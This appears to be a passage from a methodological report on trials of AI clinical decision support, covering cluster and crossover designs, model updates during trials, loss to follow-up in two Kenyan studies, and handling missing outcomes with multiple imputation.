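A hospital trial of about that size found a difference in deaths. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the trial, in which software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients admitted through emergency or internal medicine departments. In the intervention group, the software warned the physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died. If the groups were equal in size, about 630 patients died, compared with six in the Kenyan trial. The reduction was mainly among patients whose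 electrocardiograms the software had classed as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and here you can read it much like a ratio of rates.

This trial randomised individual patients, and each of its 39 physicians could treat patients in both groups. Contamination was probably less of a problem than it would be with AI Consult, because a physician learns little about the next patient from a warning that one patient is likely to die.

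Enrolling only high-risk patients works badly when the suspected harm is a missed warning. If the AI selects the patients, those whose risk it underestimates never enter the trial. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that offered places to women with a clear mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomised them to have an MRI scan or not. That design can show whether the scan helps women the AI has flagged, but not how many cancers the AI missed in the other 93%. Selecting patients by age or vital signs avoids this problem, but the result still may not apply to the patients left out, who are the majority when a tool runs at every visit. False reassurance may also do the most damage among people who do not look ill.

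### Recruiting more clinicians or hospitals

For a fixed number of patients, a trial with many small clusters provides more information than one with a few large clusters. With the ρ of 0.0056 implied by the Kenyan plan, 90,000 patients spread over 1,000 clinicians provide about as much information as 60,000 independent patients, compared with about 15,000 if 100 clinicians see the same 90,000.

In the GOLDEN BRIDGE II stroke trial, Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave 38 of 77 Chinese hospitals software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment (*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). The primary outcome was a new stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease within three months. The planners had aimed for 21,689 patients to detect a 26% relative reduction, according to *Rationale and design of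 the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, a much smaller effect than the halving assumed in the Kenyan trial. GOLDEN BRIDGE II enrolled 21,603 patients and found a 26% relative reduction.

A third trial, described in *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care*, tested software that recalculated inpatients' risk of blood clots every six hours and texted doctors about those at high risk. The review gives only the relative and absolute reductions, so the two event rates in the last row of this table are calculated from them.

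| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | 21,603 | New vascular event, 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Electrocardiogram warnings | 15,965 | Death, 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | 16% lower |
| Blood clot warnings | 19,785 | Clot acquired in hospital | About 0.27% | About 0.5% | 46% lower |

These trials show that AI assistance can be tested against major events with around 20,000 patients if the patients are ill enough or the effect is large. They are less informative about how the benefit arose. In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, hospitals with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended care and the others 89.8%, a small difference to explain a quarter fewer vascular events. The software may have improved care in ways the measures missed, but the hospitals also knew which group they were in and may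 have differed from the start. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in disability or in deaths from all causes. In the blood clot trial, the share of patients who received appropriate prevention did not rise, so the near halving of clots is hard to explain.

Randomising whole hospitals greatly reduces precision. The confidence interval in GOLDEN BRIDGE II is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be if all patients were independent, so the design effect was roughly 2.6 and the 21,603 patients provided as much information as about 8,000 independent patients. Adding hospitals to compensate requires approvals, training and a connection to the record system at each one. It fails if the software works properly with only some record systems, because the trial then averages over hospitals where clinicians effectively lacked the tool.

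### Switching clinicians between AI and usual care

In a *cluster crossover* trial, every clinician works for one period with the tool and for another without it, in random order. Comparing clinicians with themselves removes the lasting differences between them, which are what limit a trial at Penda. If m is the number of patients per clinician in each period, the design effect becomes

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

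Here ρ is the correlation between two patients of the same clinician in the same period, and η is the correlation when the two patients are in different periods. If clinicians' habits are stable, η is nearly as large as ρ and the two terms almost cancel.

If ρ is 0.0056, an ordinary trial with 100 clinicians could not detect a 25% fall in serious adverse events, however many patients they saw. A crossover trial with the same number of clinicians and an η of 80% of ρ could detect it if each clinician saw about 1,750 patients per period. The total would be 350,000 patients, somewhat fewer than Penda sees in a year. If η is below about 70% of ρ, the crossover trial could not detect the fall with any number of patients.

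Crossover designs suit AI assistance badly because clinicians keep what they learned from the tool after it is switched off, so a control period that follows an AI period is partly assisted. Harm can carry over too. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. If a tool erodes skills like this, its harm appears in both periods and partly cancels out in the comparison. A break of a few weeks between the periods may not restore those skills.

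A staggered rollout, or *stepped-wedge* trial, avoids this because hospitals switch in only one direction. Every hospital starts without the tool and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for such a trial. Its primary outcome is cardiac arrest in hospital, especially among high-risk patients, and deaths are a secondary outcome. The design appeals to hospitals that have already decided to adopt a tool, since they all eventually get it.

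The drawback of a staggered rollout is that patients with the tool are, on average, treated later in the trial than patients without it. If a malaria season begins halfway through the rollout, the tool will seem to cause admissions unless the analysis compares hospitals within the same month. That comparison can still be biased if the season hits some hospitals harder than others. Every hospital also has to supply outcome data from the first day of the trial, months before some of them receive the software.

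### Pooling trials planned together

Several teams can each run a trial of affordable size and agree beforehand to combine the results. About two trials the size of the Kenyan one would be enough to detect a doubling of serious adverse events. Detecting a 50% rise would take seven such trials, and detecting a 25% fall would take nineteen, if serious events are equally common everywhere.

The agreement has to come before anyone knows the results, because otherwise teams may decide whether to join based on what they found. It should fix the definition of a serious event, the length of follow-up and the method of finding events. Adding together the serious events from the two Kenyan studies, for example, would be meaningless because the investigators looked for them in such different ways. The pooled analysis also has to compare patients within each trial before combining the trials, or differences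 between countries could reverse the result, as differences between clinics did in Kenya.

Most of the extra work is coordinating the teams, which may be manageable in this field. Leading investigators of both Kenyan studies co-wrote *Trials for LLM-supported clinical decisions in African primary healthcare* (Mateen, Menon and colleagues, 2025), and that collaboration is a reasonable starting point for agreeing on common definitions.

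Pooling trials fails when the tools' effects differ so much that the average describes none of them. If one tool prevents admissions and another causes them, the combined estimate may be close to zero. The teams should therefore also report each trial separately, though each will be too small to show which tool is harmful.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once a tool is in general use, the number of patients is no longer the main obstacle to detecting rarer harms. At the trial's event rate, about 120 serious events would follow each month's visits to Penda, and a 25% rise would be nearly three times the usual chance variation from month to month. If Penda knew about all of them, it could notice such a rise within a month or two. But it could not tell whether the software, the season or a hospital closure had caused the rise.

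Comparisons of patients treated with and without a deployed tool also can't show by themselves that the tool caused a difference in outcomes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of software that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Deaths were lower with the alerts, but the alerts may not have been the reason. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* used hospital admission codes to compare deaths and heart attacks between patient populations after a national programme introduced AI analysis of heart scans. Doctors decide which patients get this analysis, so the populations can differ in ways the codes do not record.

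Monitoring can also miss a problem if nobody checks the software against outcomes. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that a hospital was already using. When researchers tested the model, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A clinic network can keep a fair comparison after the rollout by leaving a random tenth of its clinicians in shadow mode. This takes 2.8 times as many patients as an equal split for the same precision, but patients are plentiful at that stage. Keeping clinicians in shadow mode becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that the tool helps. The network also needs a reliable way to learn about admissions and deaths, which would be the expensive part for Penda.

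### Measuring fewer patients more closely

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker with three years of training saw each patient first and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

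Each patient had both an assisted and an unassisted plan, so differences between patients did not affect the comparison. The physicians' ratings cover only about 450 patients because a software fault prevented proper randomisation of the order of the plans in the first weeks. For the proportion of plans with any error, these 450 patients gave roughly the same precision as 3,600 patients divided between two separate groups. This calculation does not account for the plans all coming from only 21 health workers.

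The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64.2% of unassisted plans, and that share was 0.9 percentage points lower with assistance (interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher). Assisted plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless. The laboratory results were also mixed. Assisted health workers ordered fewer tests that came back negative for malaria but more that came back negative for the other two conditions, and they did not find significantly more patients with any of the three.

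Abaluck and colleagues gave the notes of 59 cases to three academic physicians who had not met the patients. They chose these cases because the on-site physician had seen serious potential harm or a large change between the unassisted and assisted plans. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the assisted plans. In the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients, the error rate fell by only 3.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

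This strengthens the doubts about the 2025 Penda study, whose raters also saw only the notes. But the on-site physicians may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement seemed to concern uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic physicians had more training and may have judged its long-term risks better. The on-site physicians also guessed which plan was AI-assisted somewhat better than chance, although adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

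On-site assessment requires a second consultation for every patient and a good deal of physicians' time. No patient is treated on the model's advice, so nobody is exposed to its mistakes, but the effects on patients can't be measured either. The samples are also far too small to detect rare errors. The approach is most useful before a large trial, to find out whether the advice improves care enough to justify the trial.

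### When the model changes before the trial ends

Large trials take years, and AI models change faster than that. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, when the last women completed two years of follow-up. The main result appeared 13 months later.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version of the model on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave 87.1% the top score of 10, and the new version gave 93.5% that score. Of the 200 interval cancers, the old version gave the top score to 90 and the new version to 89.

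The two versions therefore gave the top score to almost the same number of interval cancers, MASAI's safety outcome, but not to the same ones. The new version raised 23 to the top score and lowered 24 from it. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would have read those 24 examinations instead of two. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be free of cancer (31.4%, up from 25.2%), which might lead to more false alarms. The comparison makes it plausible that MASAI's result holds for version 2.1, but no radiologist used either version's scores to read these mammograms, so it can't show how many cancers radiologists would have missed with either one.

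One solution is to lock the version throughout a trial, as McKinney and colleagues suggest. This gives a clear result for that version, but the tool may be obsolete by the time the result is available. The supplier must also keep the old model running. For a tool like AI Consult, the standing instruction has to be locked too, since changing the guidelines or the rules for red alerts can alter the advice as much as a new model does.

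Alternatively, investigators can let the makers update the tool during the trial. Because the control group continues throughout, they can compare each version with control patients from the same months. The overall result is then an average across versions. Detecting whether one version is more harmful than another takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size, even if the update comes exactly halfway. A dangerous update near the end of the trial could go unnoticed.

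Some of what a trial has established remains valid after an update:

| What the trial established | Does it carry over? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Event rates without the tool, differences between clinicians, methods of follow-up | Yes, in the same clinics | Nothing, unless the patients change |
| Time per visit and the share of alerts clinicians follow | Only if alerts are about as frequent, long and intrusive as before | The number and length of alerts, in shadow mode |
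| Accuracy of the advice and missed warnings | No | Both versions on the same records, rated by reviewers who do not know the version |
| How well clinicians catch wrong advice | No, because they may check less if the tool is usually right | A small experiment with planted errors |
| Effect on patients | Only as a starting estimate | A new randomised comparison, if the advice or the tool's role has changed much |

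Running both versions on old records takes few resources, and reviewers can focus on the cases where the versions disagree. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs per record, or reviewers will mistake this variation for an effect of the update. The records should include every serious event from the original trial and preferably come from the control group. Software does not change a mammogram, but a clinician using AI Consult may already have corrected mistakes in the notes in response to the old version's alerts. The new version would then be judged on notes that no longer contain those mistakes.

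A new trial is most clearly necessary when an update changes which tasks clinicians leave to the AI. MASAI's result supports using AI in place of the second radiologist for examinations with scores of 1 to 9. It would not support letting a later version clear those examinations without any radiologist, however well that version performed on stored mammograms.

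## Keeping patients in follow-up and checking who was lost

Follow-up differed widely between the two Kenyan studies, although they ran one after the other in the same clinic network. Penda heard back from only 39% of patients in the 2025 study, while the 2026 trial lost about 1% of its patients to follow-up.

| | 2025 Penda study | 2026 Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Penda's general form, for 78% of eligible visits | Individual written consent, from 97% of eligible patients |
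| Callers | Penda's call centre | Research assistants who did not know the group |
| Calls | Day 8 | Days 3 and 14, then daily if unanswered |
| Patients with AI Consult | 7,919 of 20,589 responded (38.5%) | 61 of 4,888 lost (1.2%) |
| Patients without AI Consult | 7,333 of 18,990 responded (38.6%) | 29 of 4,814 lost (0.6%) |

Even the patients who answered in 2025 gave limited information about serious harm. Korom and colleagues reproduce the callers' script, which had two fixed questions: whether the patient felt better and whether they had sought treatment elsewhere. Callers noted hospital admissions and deaths under further comments, so a patient without such a note could still have been admitted or died. Penda also called some sicker patients after one day, but its staff chose whom to call, so those answers can't replace the missing ones.

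### How the 2026 trial reached almost everyone

Research assistants who got no answer called again every day until they reached the patient, or until two weeks after follow-up ended for the last patient enrolled. If every patient had a 38.5% chance of answering any one call, nine calls would reach 98.7% of them. In practice, some patients answer at once and others never do because the number is wrong or the phone belongs to a neighbour. Agweyu and colleagues excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take the calls, which presumably kept out many patients who would never have answered.

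Consent probably helped too. Patients in the 2025 study had agreed to follow-up calls only as part of Penda's general consent form, whereas those in the 2026 trial had discussed the study with a research assistant and knew to expect the calls. The consent process, the callers and the number of calls all changed together, so the two studies can't show how much each contributed, and a clinic that copies only the daily calls may not reach 99% follow-up.

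Persistent calling can make the answers less accurate. Under the trial's rule, assistants could keep calling a patient enrolled on the first day until 13 August 2025, 14 weeks after that patient's follow-up ended. Someone who answers that late has to remember whether a clinic visit in May fell within a particular fortnight. Investigators should record the date of each successful call and check whether patients reached later report fewer events.

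### What the exclusions do to generalisability

The 1% loss applies to people who had already agreed to take calls. Research assistants screened 17,626 patients and found 6,713 of them (38%) ineligible. The reasons included planned wellness visits, emergencies and being unable to take calls, but Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many patients were ineligible for each reason.

The 2026 trial's main analysis has outcomes for 53% of everyone screened. The 2025 study has patient reports for about 29% of eligible visits if visits without general consent are included in the total. This comparison still slightly favours the 2025 study, because its total already excludes wellness visits. Even so, the studies differ by less than the 99% and 39% figures suggest.

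Excluding people before the consultation doesn't bias the comparison between the groups if the same rule applies whichever clinician they are about to see, but it does limit which patients the result applies to. People who can't take calls may be poorer than the rest. They also can't easily call the clinic when they get worse, so a missed diagnosis could harm them more. Agweyu and colleagues add that a private network of urban clinics may not represent rural or public ones.

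Researchers running future trials could report how many people they excluded for lack of a telephone. If the ethics committee allows it, they could also use records without names to compare these people's later clinic visits with those of enrolled patients.

### Exclusions after allocation

Few of the patients missing from the 2026 trial's main analysis were lost to follow-up. Of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented, 1,244 were left out of the analysis, all after the investigators had randomised the clinicians.

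| Reason | Patients | With / without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician had not consented to take part | 570 | Not applicable |
| Clinicians from both groups saw the patient | 306 | Both |
| Several clinicians from the same group saw the patient | 254 | 130 / 124 |
| Lost to follow-up | 90 | 61 / 29 |
| No link to the medical record | 13 | Not given |
| Patient withdrew | 11 | 4 / 7 |

Leaving out the 570 should be harmless, because their clinicians presumably belonged to neither group. It is less clear why the 254 were excluded. The text gives possible misclassification as the reason, but according to the flow diagram, all their clinicians were in the same group, so there is no doubt about whether those clinicians had AI Consult.

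The exclusions also conflict with the trial's description of its analysis as intention to treat. Agweyu and colleagues write in their methods that they kept protocol deviations in that analysis and removed them only from the per-protocol one, which covers patients whose care followed the protocol. But the 9,347 patients in the intention-to-treat analysis include neither the 254 nor the 306. The per-protocol analysis drops only 33 more, all from the control group. Because the two analyses cover nearly the same patients, their matching odds ratios of 0.77 do not show that the exclusions were harmless.

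The trial may have excluded the 254 because its model adjusts for the clinician and, in its simplest form, allows only one clinician per patient. Assigning each patient to the first clinician who saw them would have solved this.

The exclusions could matter if the tool affects who leaves the analysis. For example, a red alert may prompt a clinician to ask a colleague for a second opinion, and such patients may be among the most likely to be hospitalised. The similar numbers of exclusions, 130 and 124, don't rule this out, since the two groups could have lost different kinds of patients.

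A stricter analysis may still be possible. The flow diagram lists another 6 withdrawals and 12 losses to follow-up. These fit the totals only if they belong to the 889 patients whom the investigators removed before dividing the rest by group. That suggests the research assistants also followed up the other 871 of those 889 patients.

Few patients were lost to follow-up, but the 90 losses were split unevenly between the groups, 61 to 29. If patients were independent, chance would produce a difference this large in about 1 in 1,000 trials. With the planned design effect of 1.5, it would do so in fewer than 1 in 100. The tool may have contributed to the difference, or the clinics that supplied most of the AI group may have had patients who were harder to reach.

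In the AI group, the trial lost 61 patients to follow-up and recorded a hospitalisation or death in 14, so a few unrecorded events among the lost patients could noticeably change the count. A loss of 1% would matter little for an outcome that affects a third of patients.

### Planning for complete outcomes

Some missing data is normal. Jakobsen, Gluud and colleagues (2017), in *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*, cite a review of 77 trials in four leading medical journals, of which 95% reported missing outcomes. They argue that preventing missing data will often matter more than choosing between valid statistical methods for dealing with it. Their advice on planning, applied to a trial of AI assistance, leads to these steps:

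1. **Name the outcomes the trial can't do without.** In a safety trial, these are hospitalisation and death. Callers should ask about them first, in case the patient hangs up, and accept an answer from a relative.
2. **Monitor missing outcomes while the trial is running.** The database should flag an outcome as soon as it is overdue. A weekly count by clinic and clinician shows where calls are failing. The safety board should also see the count by group, because an imbalance like 61 against 29 is easier to investigate while patients still remember the visit.
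3. **Make a named person responsible.** The protocol should set out what that person does and when, such as trying a second number after five unanswered calls and a relative after ten.
4. **Ask for permission to trace patients at enrolment.** This means getting a second telephone number, a relative's name, and consent to a home visit and a search of hospital records. A patient who has disappeared can't give permission later.

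Investigators should also take outcomes from existing records wherever they can. Korom and colleagues counted unplanned return visits to Penda. These followed 6.0% of visits with AI Consult and 6.2% of visits without it. The narrow confidence intervals indicate that this count covers nearly every visit in the main study period, including visits by patients who never answered the telephone. However, it does not include care that patients received outside Penda.

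Loss to follow-up doesn't affect outcomes measured before the patient leaves, such as the on-site physicians' ratings in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues. But these outcomes don't show whether the patient recovers.

### Which measures raise response rates

Investigators can test ways of keeping patients in a trial by randomising them within a trial that is already running. Brueton, Tierney and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials*, pooled experiments of this kind. *Interventions to improve recruitment and retention in clinical trials* summarises the results of a review of 38 trials, most of which tried to get more people to return a questionnaire:

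| Measure | Relative increase in response (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Including money with the questionnaire | 18% (9% to 28%) |
| Offering money | 25% (14% to 38%) |
| Paying more instead of less | 12% (4% to 22%) |
| Recorded delivery (one trial) | 108% (11% to 287%) |
| Telling participants which group they are in (one trial) | 37% (16% to 63%) |

The review found no clear benefit from gifts, donations to charity, or shorter or clearer questionnaires.

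Monetary incentives have the best evidence for improving response rates, but they would not have been enough in Nairobi, where a 25% relative increase would have raised the response rate from 38.5% to about 48%. Recorded delivery has no obvious equivalent for telephone calls. Telling patients which group they are in is a bad idea in a trial that asks them how they feel, because their opinion of AI could influence their answers.

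Trial teams plan reminders more often than any other retention measure, according to *How do trial teams plan for retention during the design stage*, but the evidence for them is weak, except that telephone reminders may work much better than postal ones. Elfeky, Gillies and colleagues (2020) considered the randomised evidence so sparse that they reviewed non-randomised studies as well, in *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials*.

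A trial team can add to this evidence at little cost, for example by offering mobile phone credit to a random half of its patients, with equal numbers from the groups with and without AI assistance. About 1,060 patients in each half would give 80% power to detect a rise in response from 39% to 45%.

### Equal response rates can hide bias

The nearly equal response rates in the 2025 study, 38.5% and 38.6%, do not rule out a serious bias. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group and the tool has no effect on recovery, so that 100 patients in each group are still unwell a week later, but the tool changes which patients answer the follow-up call.

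| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unwell patients who respond | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Well patients who respond | 360 of 900 (40%) | 340 of 900 (37.8%) |
| Overall response rate | 39% | 39% |
| Unwell among those who respond | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Unwell among those who do not | 11.5% | 8.2% |

A tool with no effect on illness appears to increase it by two-thirds, and the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02, ignoring clustering). If the two columns were swapped, the same tool would appear to prevent 40% of illness.

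Such a pattern is plausible. In the 2025 study, the physicians who rated notes found that clinicians with AI Consult left out important advice to the patient less often. A patient who knows which symptoms to watch for may be more willing to answer the clinic's call when those symptoms persist, though nobody knows whether this happened at Penda.

Equal response rates would be more reassuring if the tool could only make patients more likely to answer, or only less likely, because equal rates would then mean that it had changed nobody's response. Economists call this condition monotonicity. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) points out that equal rates are not sufficient without it. The invented trial does not meet the condition, because the tool raises response among unwell patients and lowers it among well ones.

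Even if the tool does not change who responds to follow-up, the result may apply only to the people who respond. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* gives an example from a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor families. Response rates differed between the groups by 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For one outcome, the value of a household's productive assets, a statistical test found no problem with the comparison among respondents, but it rejected the comparison's validity for the whole study population. The test may have missed a problem among respondents.

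*Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* warns against taking similar dropout rates as proof that a result is unbiased. It treats some very tidy figures, such as no losses in a long and demanding study, as suspicious because they may indicate fabricated data.

### Checks on who was lost

Some common checks would miss the bias in the invented trial. This table shows what each would find.

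| Check | Without AI | With AI | Would it reveal the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 39% | 39% | No |
| Responders who had a fever at the first visit | 32.3% | 33.8% | No, the difference is too small |
| Return visits in clinic records, responders / non-responders | 5.8% / 7.2% | 7.7% / 6.0% | Yes, in a large study |
| Non-responders found to be unwell when traced | 11.5% | 8.2% | Yes, if the sample is large enough |

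The row on fever assumes that 60% of the patients who stay unwell had a fever at the first visit, compared with 30% of the others. Fever is therefore a fairly good predictor, yet the responders in the two groups look almost the same. Age, sex and method of payment usually predict recovery less well, so comparing them is even less likely to reveal a problem. A clear difference in such characteristics is a warning, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the missing follow-up caused no bias. Jakobsen and colleagues similarly advise against assuming that data are missing completely at random just because Little's test, a formal test of that assumption, gives a non-significant result.

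The row on return visits assumes that 40% of unwell patients and 3% of well ones come back to the clinic. Without AI, patients who don't respond return more often than those who do, but with AI they return less often. This reversal could easily be chance in a trial with 1,000 patients per group, but would be hard to dismiss as chance with 10,000 per group. The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues was large enough for a check like this, with return-visit data covering just under 40,000 visits at most, including more than 23,000 in the main period.

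Call records can also suggest how sick the missing patients are. If patients who answer the first call are healthier than those who answer the fifth, the patients who never answer are probably sicker still. The investigators should look for this trend in each trial group separately, because a difference between the groups is a sign of bias. They should also record why each call failed to reach the patient. They can infer little about a patient's health from a disconnected number, but if a relative answers and says the patient is in hospital, they have the outcome.

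For outcomes on a scale, such as a pain score, Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues (2023), in *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout*, propose comparing the spread of scores between groups. If the tool changes every patient's score by the same amount, it doesn't change the spread, so a difference in spread among the patients still in follow-up suggests that dropout depended on the score. A tool that helps some patients more than others would also change the spread, so a difference could have either cause. For a yes-or-no outcome, the check adds nothing, because the event rate determines the spread.

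### Tracing a random sample of non-responders

The most direct check is to choose some non-responders at random and try intensively to find them, by calling at different hours, contacting relatives and visiting their homes. This costs far less than visiting everyone, and it measures the missing outcomes instead of guessing at them.

Suppose the invented trial had 10,000 patients in each group, of whom 6,100 did not respond, and tracers found a random 600 of those. The estimate for each group combines responders and non-responders in their true proportions:

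- Without AI: 0.39 × 7.7% + 0.61 × 11.5% = 10%
- With AI: 0.39 × 12.8% + 0.61 × 8.2% = 10%

The false difference disappears, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 2 points. Analysing responders alone would give a difference of 5.1 points, with a narrower interval (3.8 to 6.5) that excludes the true value.

The sample of patients lost to follow-up has to be random, and the tracers have to find nearly everyone in it. If they find only the half who are easiest to reach, the results may still be biased, because those patients may differ from the ones still missing. The tracers should not know which trial group a patient belongs to and should make the same effort in both groups.

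Tracing a sample is much less useful for rare events. The 2025 study had no follow-up response for 24,327 visits. At the 2026 trial's overall rate, about 80 hospitalisations or deaths would have occurred within two weeks of those visits. Tracing a random tenth of the visits would find about eight, far too few to show whether the tool changed the risk. To compare hospitalisations and deaths, investigators have to trace every non-responder or find the events in hospital and death records.

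## Analysing outcomes when many are missing

In the 2025 Penda study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients (p = 0.234). These percentages leave out the three in five patients who gave no answer, so any conclusion about the whole group requires an assumption about how those patients were feeling.

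### What the patients reported

Callers offered five answers, from "much better" to "much worse". Korom and colleagues counted "about the same" and the two worse answers as not feeling better.

| | Without AI Consult (95% interval) | With AI Consult (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better at the 8-day call | 4.3% (3.7–4.9) | 3.8% (3.3–4.4) | 0.23 |
| Went to another pharmacy | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) | 3.4% (2.9–3.9) | 0.69 |
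| Went to another clinic or hospital without referral | 2.9% (2.4–3.4) | 3.0% (2.5–3.5) | 0.80 |
| Feeling worse at the next-day call | 2.2% (0.8–6.3) | 3.3% (1.5–7.1) | 0.74 |
| Unplanned return visit to Penda | 6.2% (5.8–6.7) | 6.0% (5.6–6.5) | 0.53 |

The last row comes from clinic records. The next-day row is based on very few people, and its intervals are consistent with 3 of about 136 patients without AI Consult and 6 of about 180 with it.

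Korom and colleagues do not give the number of responders behind the first row, but it can be estimated and checked against the reported intervals. The main study period, from 1 March, had 12,388 visits with AI Consult and 11,217 without. If patients responded at the same rate as in the whole study, about 4,765 and 4,331 of them answered. Those numbers reproduce both intervals, whereas the responders from the whole study would give narrower ones (3.4–4.2% and 3.9–4.8%). About 181 responders with AI Consult and 186 without it were therefore not feeling better. The proportion not feeling better was half a percentage point lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 1.3 points lower to 0.3 points higher if clustering is ignored.

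### When the responders are enough

A complete-case analysis uses only the patients whose outcome is known. *Missing data* (Carpenter and Smuk, 2021) shows that this is valid if missingness is unrelated to the outcome after adjusting for the variables in the analysis model. Korom and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the two groups' patient reports, and that test includes no variable except the group. However, 43% of the AI group's visits took place in the clinics along Thika Road, compared with 34% of the control group's. If patients at those clinics recover more slowly or answer the telephone less often, the test does not correct for it.

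An odds ratio can remain valid even when missingness depends directly on the outcome, provided the tool has no influence on who answers. Suppose, for example, that 20% of unwell patients and 40% of well patients respond in both groups.

| | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwell among all patients | 1,000 of 10,000 (10.0%) | 800 of 10,000 (8.0%) | 0.78 | −2.0 points |
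| Unwell among responders | 200 of 3,800 (5.3%) | 160 of 3,840 (4.2%) | 0.78 | −1.1 points |

The odds of being unwell among responders equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of unwell patients' response rate to well patients' response rate. Here that ratio is one half in both groups, so it cancels in the odds ratio comparing them. It does not cancel in the difference between the percentages of unwell patients, which shrinks by almost half. Case-control studies rely on the same algebra, since their investigators deliberately select people by outcome.

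The factor does not cancel if it differs between the groups. In the earlier invented trial, where response rates were equal but the result was still biased, unwell patients answered 0.75 times as often as well patients in the group without the tool, and 1.32 times as often in the group with it. The odds ratio among responders is therefore 1.32 ÷ 0.75, or 1.76, although the true value is 1.

The odds ratio in the Penda data is 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08, ignoring clustering). If unwell patients were half as likely as other patients to answer in both groups, the odds ratio would still be right, but the true percentages of unwell patients would be about 7.3% and 8.2%, an absolute benefit of 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.5.

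Absolute differences can also be biased when missingness depends only on patients' recorded characteristics. Hossain, DiazOrdaz and Bartlett (2017), in *Missing binary outcomes under covariate‐dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials*, studied the difference between the two groups' average cluster success rates. They showed that dropping patients with missing outcomes biases this difference whenever the treatment works, even if patients go missing in the same way in both groups. They expected a logistic model that includes the relevant characteristic to remain valid. An adjusted odds ratio is therefore more reliable than a difference in percentages when investigators analyse only patients with recorded outcomes.

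### Multiple imputation, step by step

Suppose 10,000 patients see clinicians in one arm of a trial, and the clinic's records show which patients made an unplanned return visit. Those who did are less likely to answer the follow-up call and more likely to be unwell.

| | Returned to the clinic | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 600 | 9,400 |
| Responders | 120 (20%) | 3,760 (40%) |
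| Unwell responders | 60 (50%) | 188 (5%) |
| Non-responders | 480 | 5,640 |

Among responders, 248 of 3,880 (6.4%) are unwell. If non-responders who returned are as likely to be unwell as responders who returned, and the same holds for patients who did not return, then 240 non-responders who returned and 282 who did not would also be unwell, for a total of 770 of 10,000 patients (7.7%). The return visit is an auxiliary variable, which helps predict the missing outcome but is not included in the main analysis.

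Multiple imputation applies this reasoning to many variables at once and keeps track of the uncertainty:

1. The analyst fits a model to the responders that predicts the outcome from the treatment group, return visits, age, clinic, vital signs and whatever else is useful.
2. For each non-responder, the computer works out a probability from the model and draws "unwell" or "better" at random with that probability. It also draws the model's coefficients from their range of uncertainty, because the model itself is only an estimate.
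3. It repeats the second step until there are many completed datasets. Jakobsen and colleagues prefer at least 50.
4. The analyst runs the planned analysis on each dataset as if nothing had been missing.
5. Rubin's rules pool the results. The pooled estimate is the average, and its variance is W + (1 + 1/K) × B, where W is the average variance within the datasets, B is the variance of the estimates between them and K is the number of datasets.

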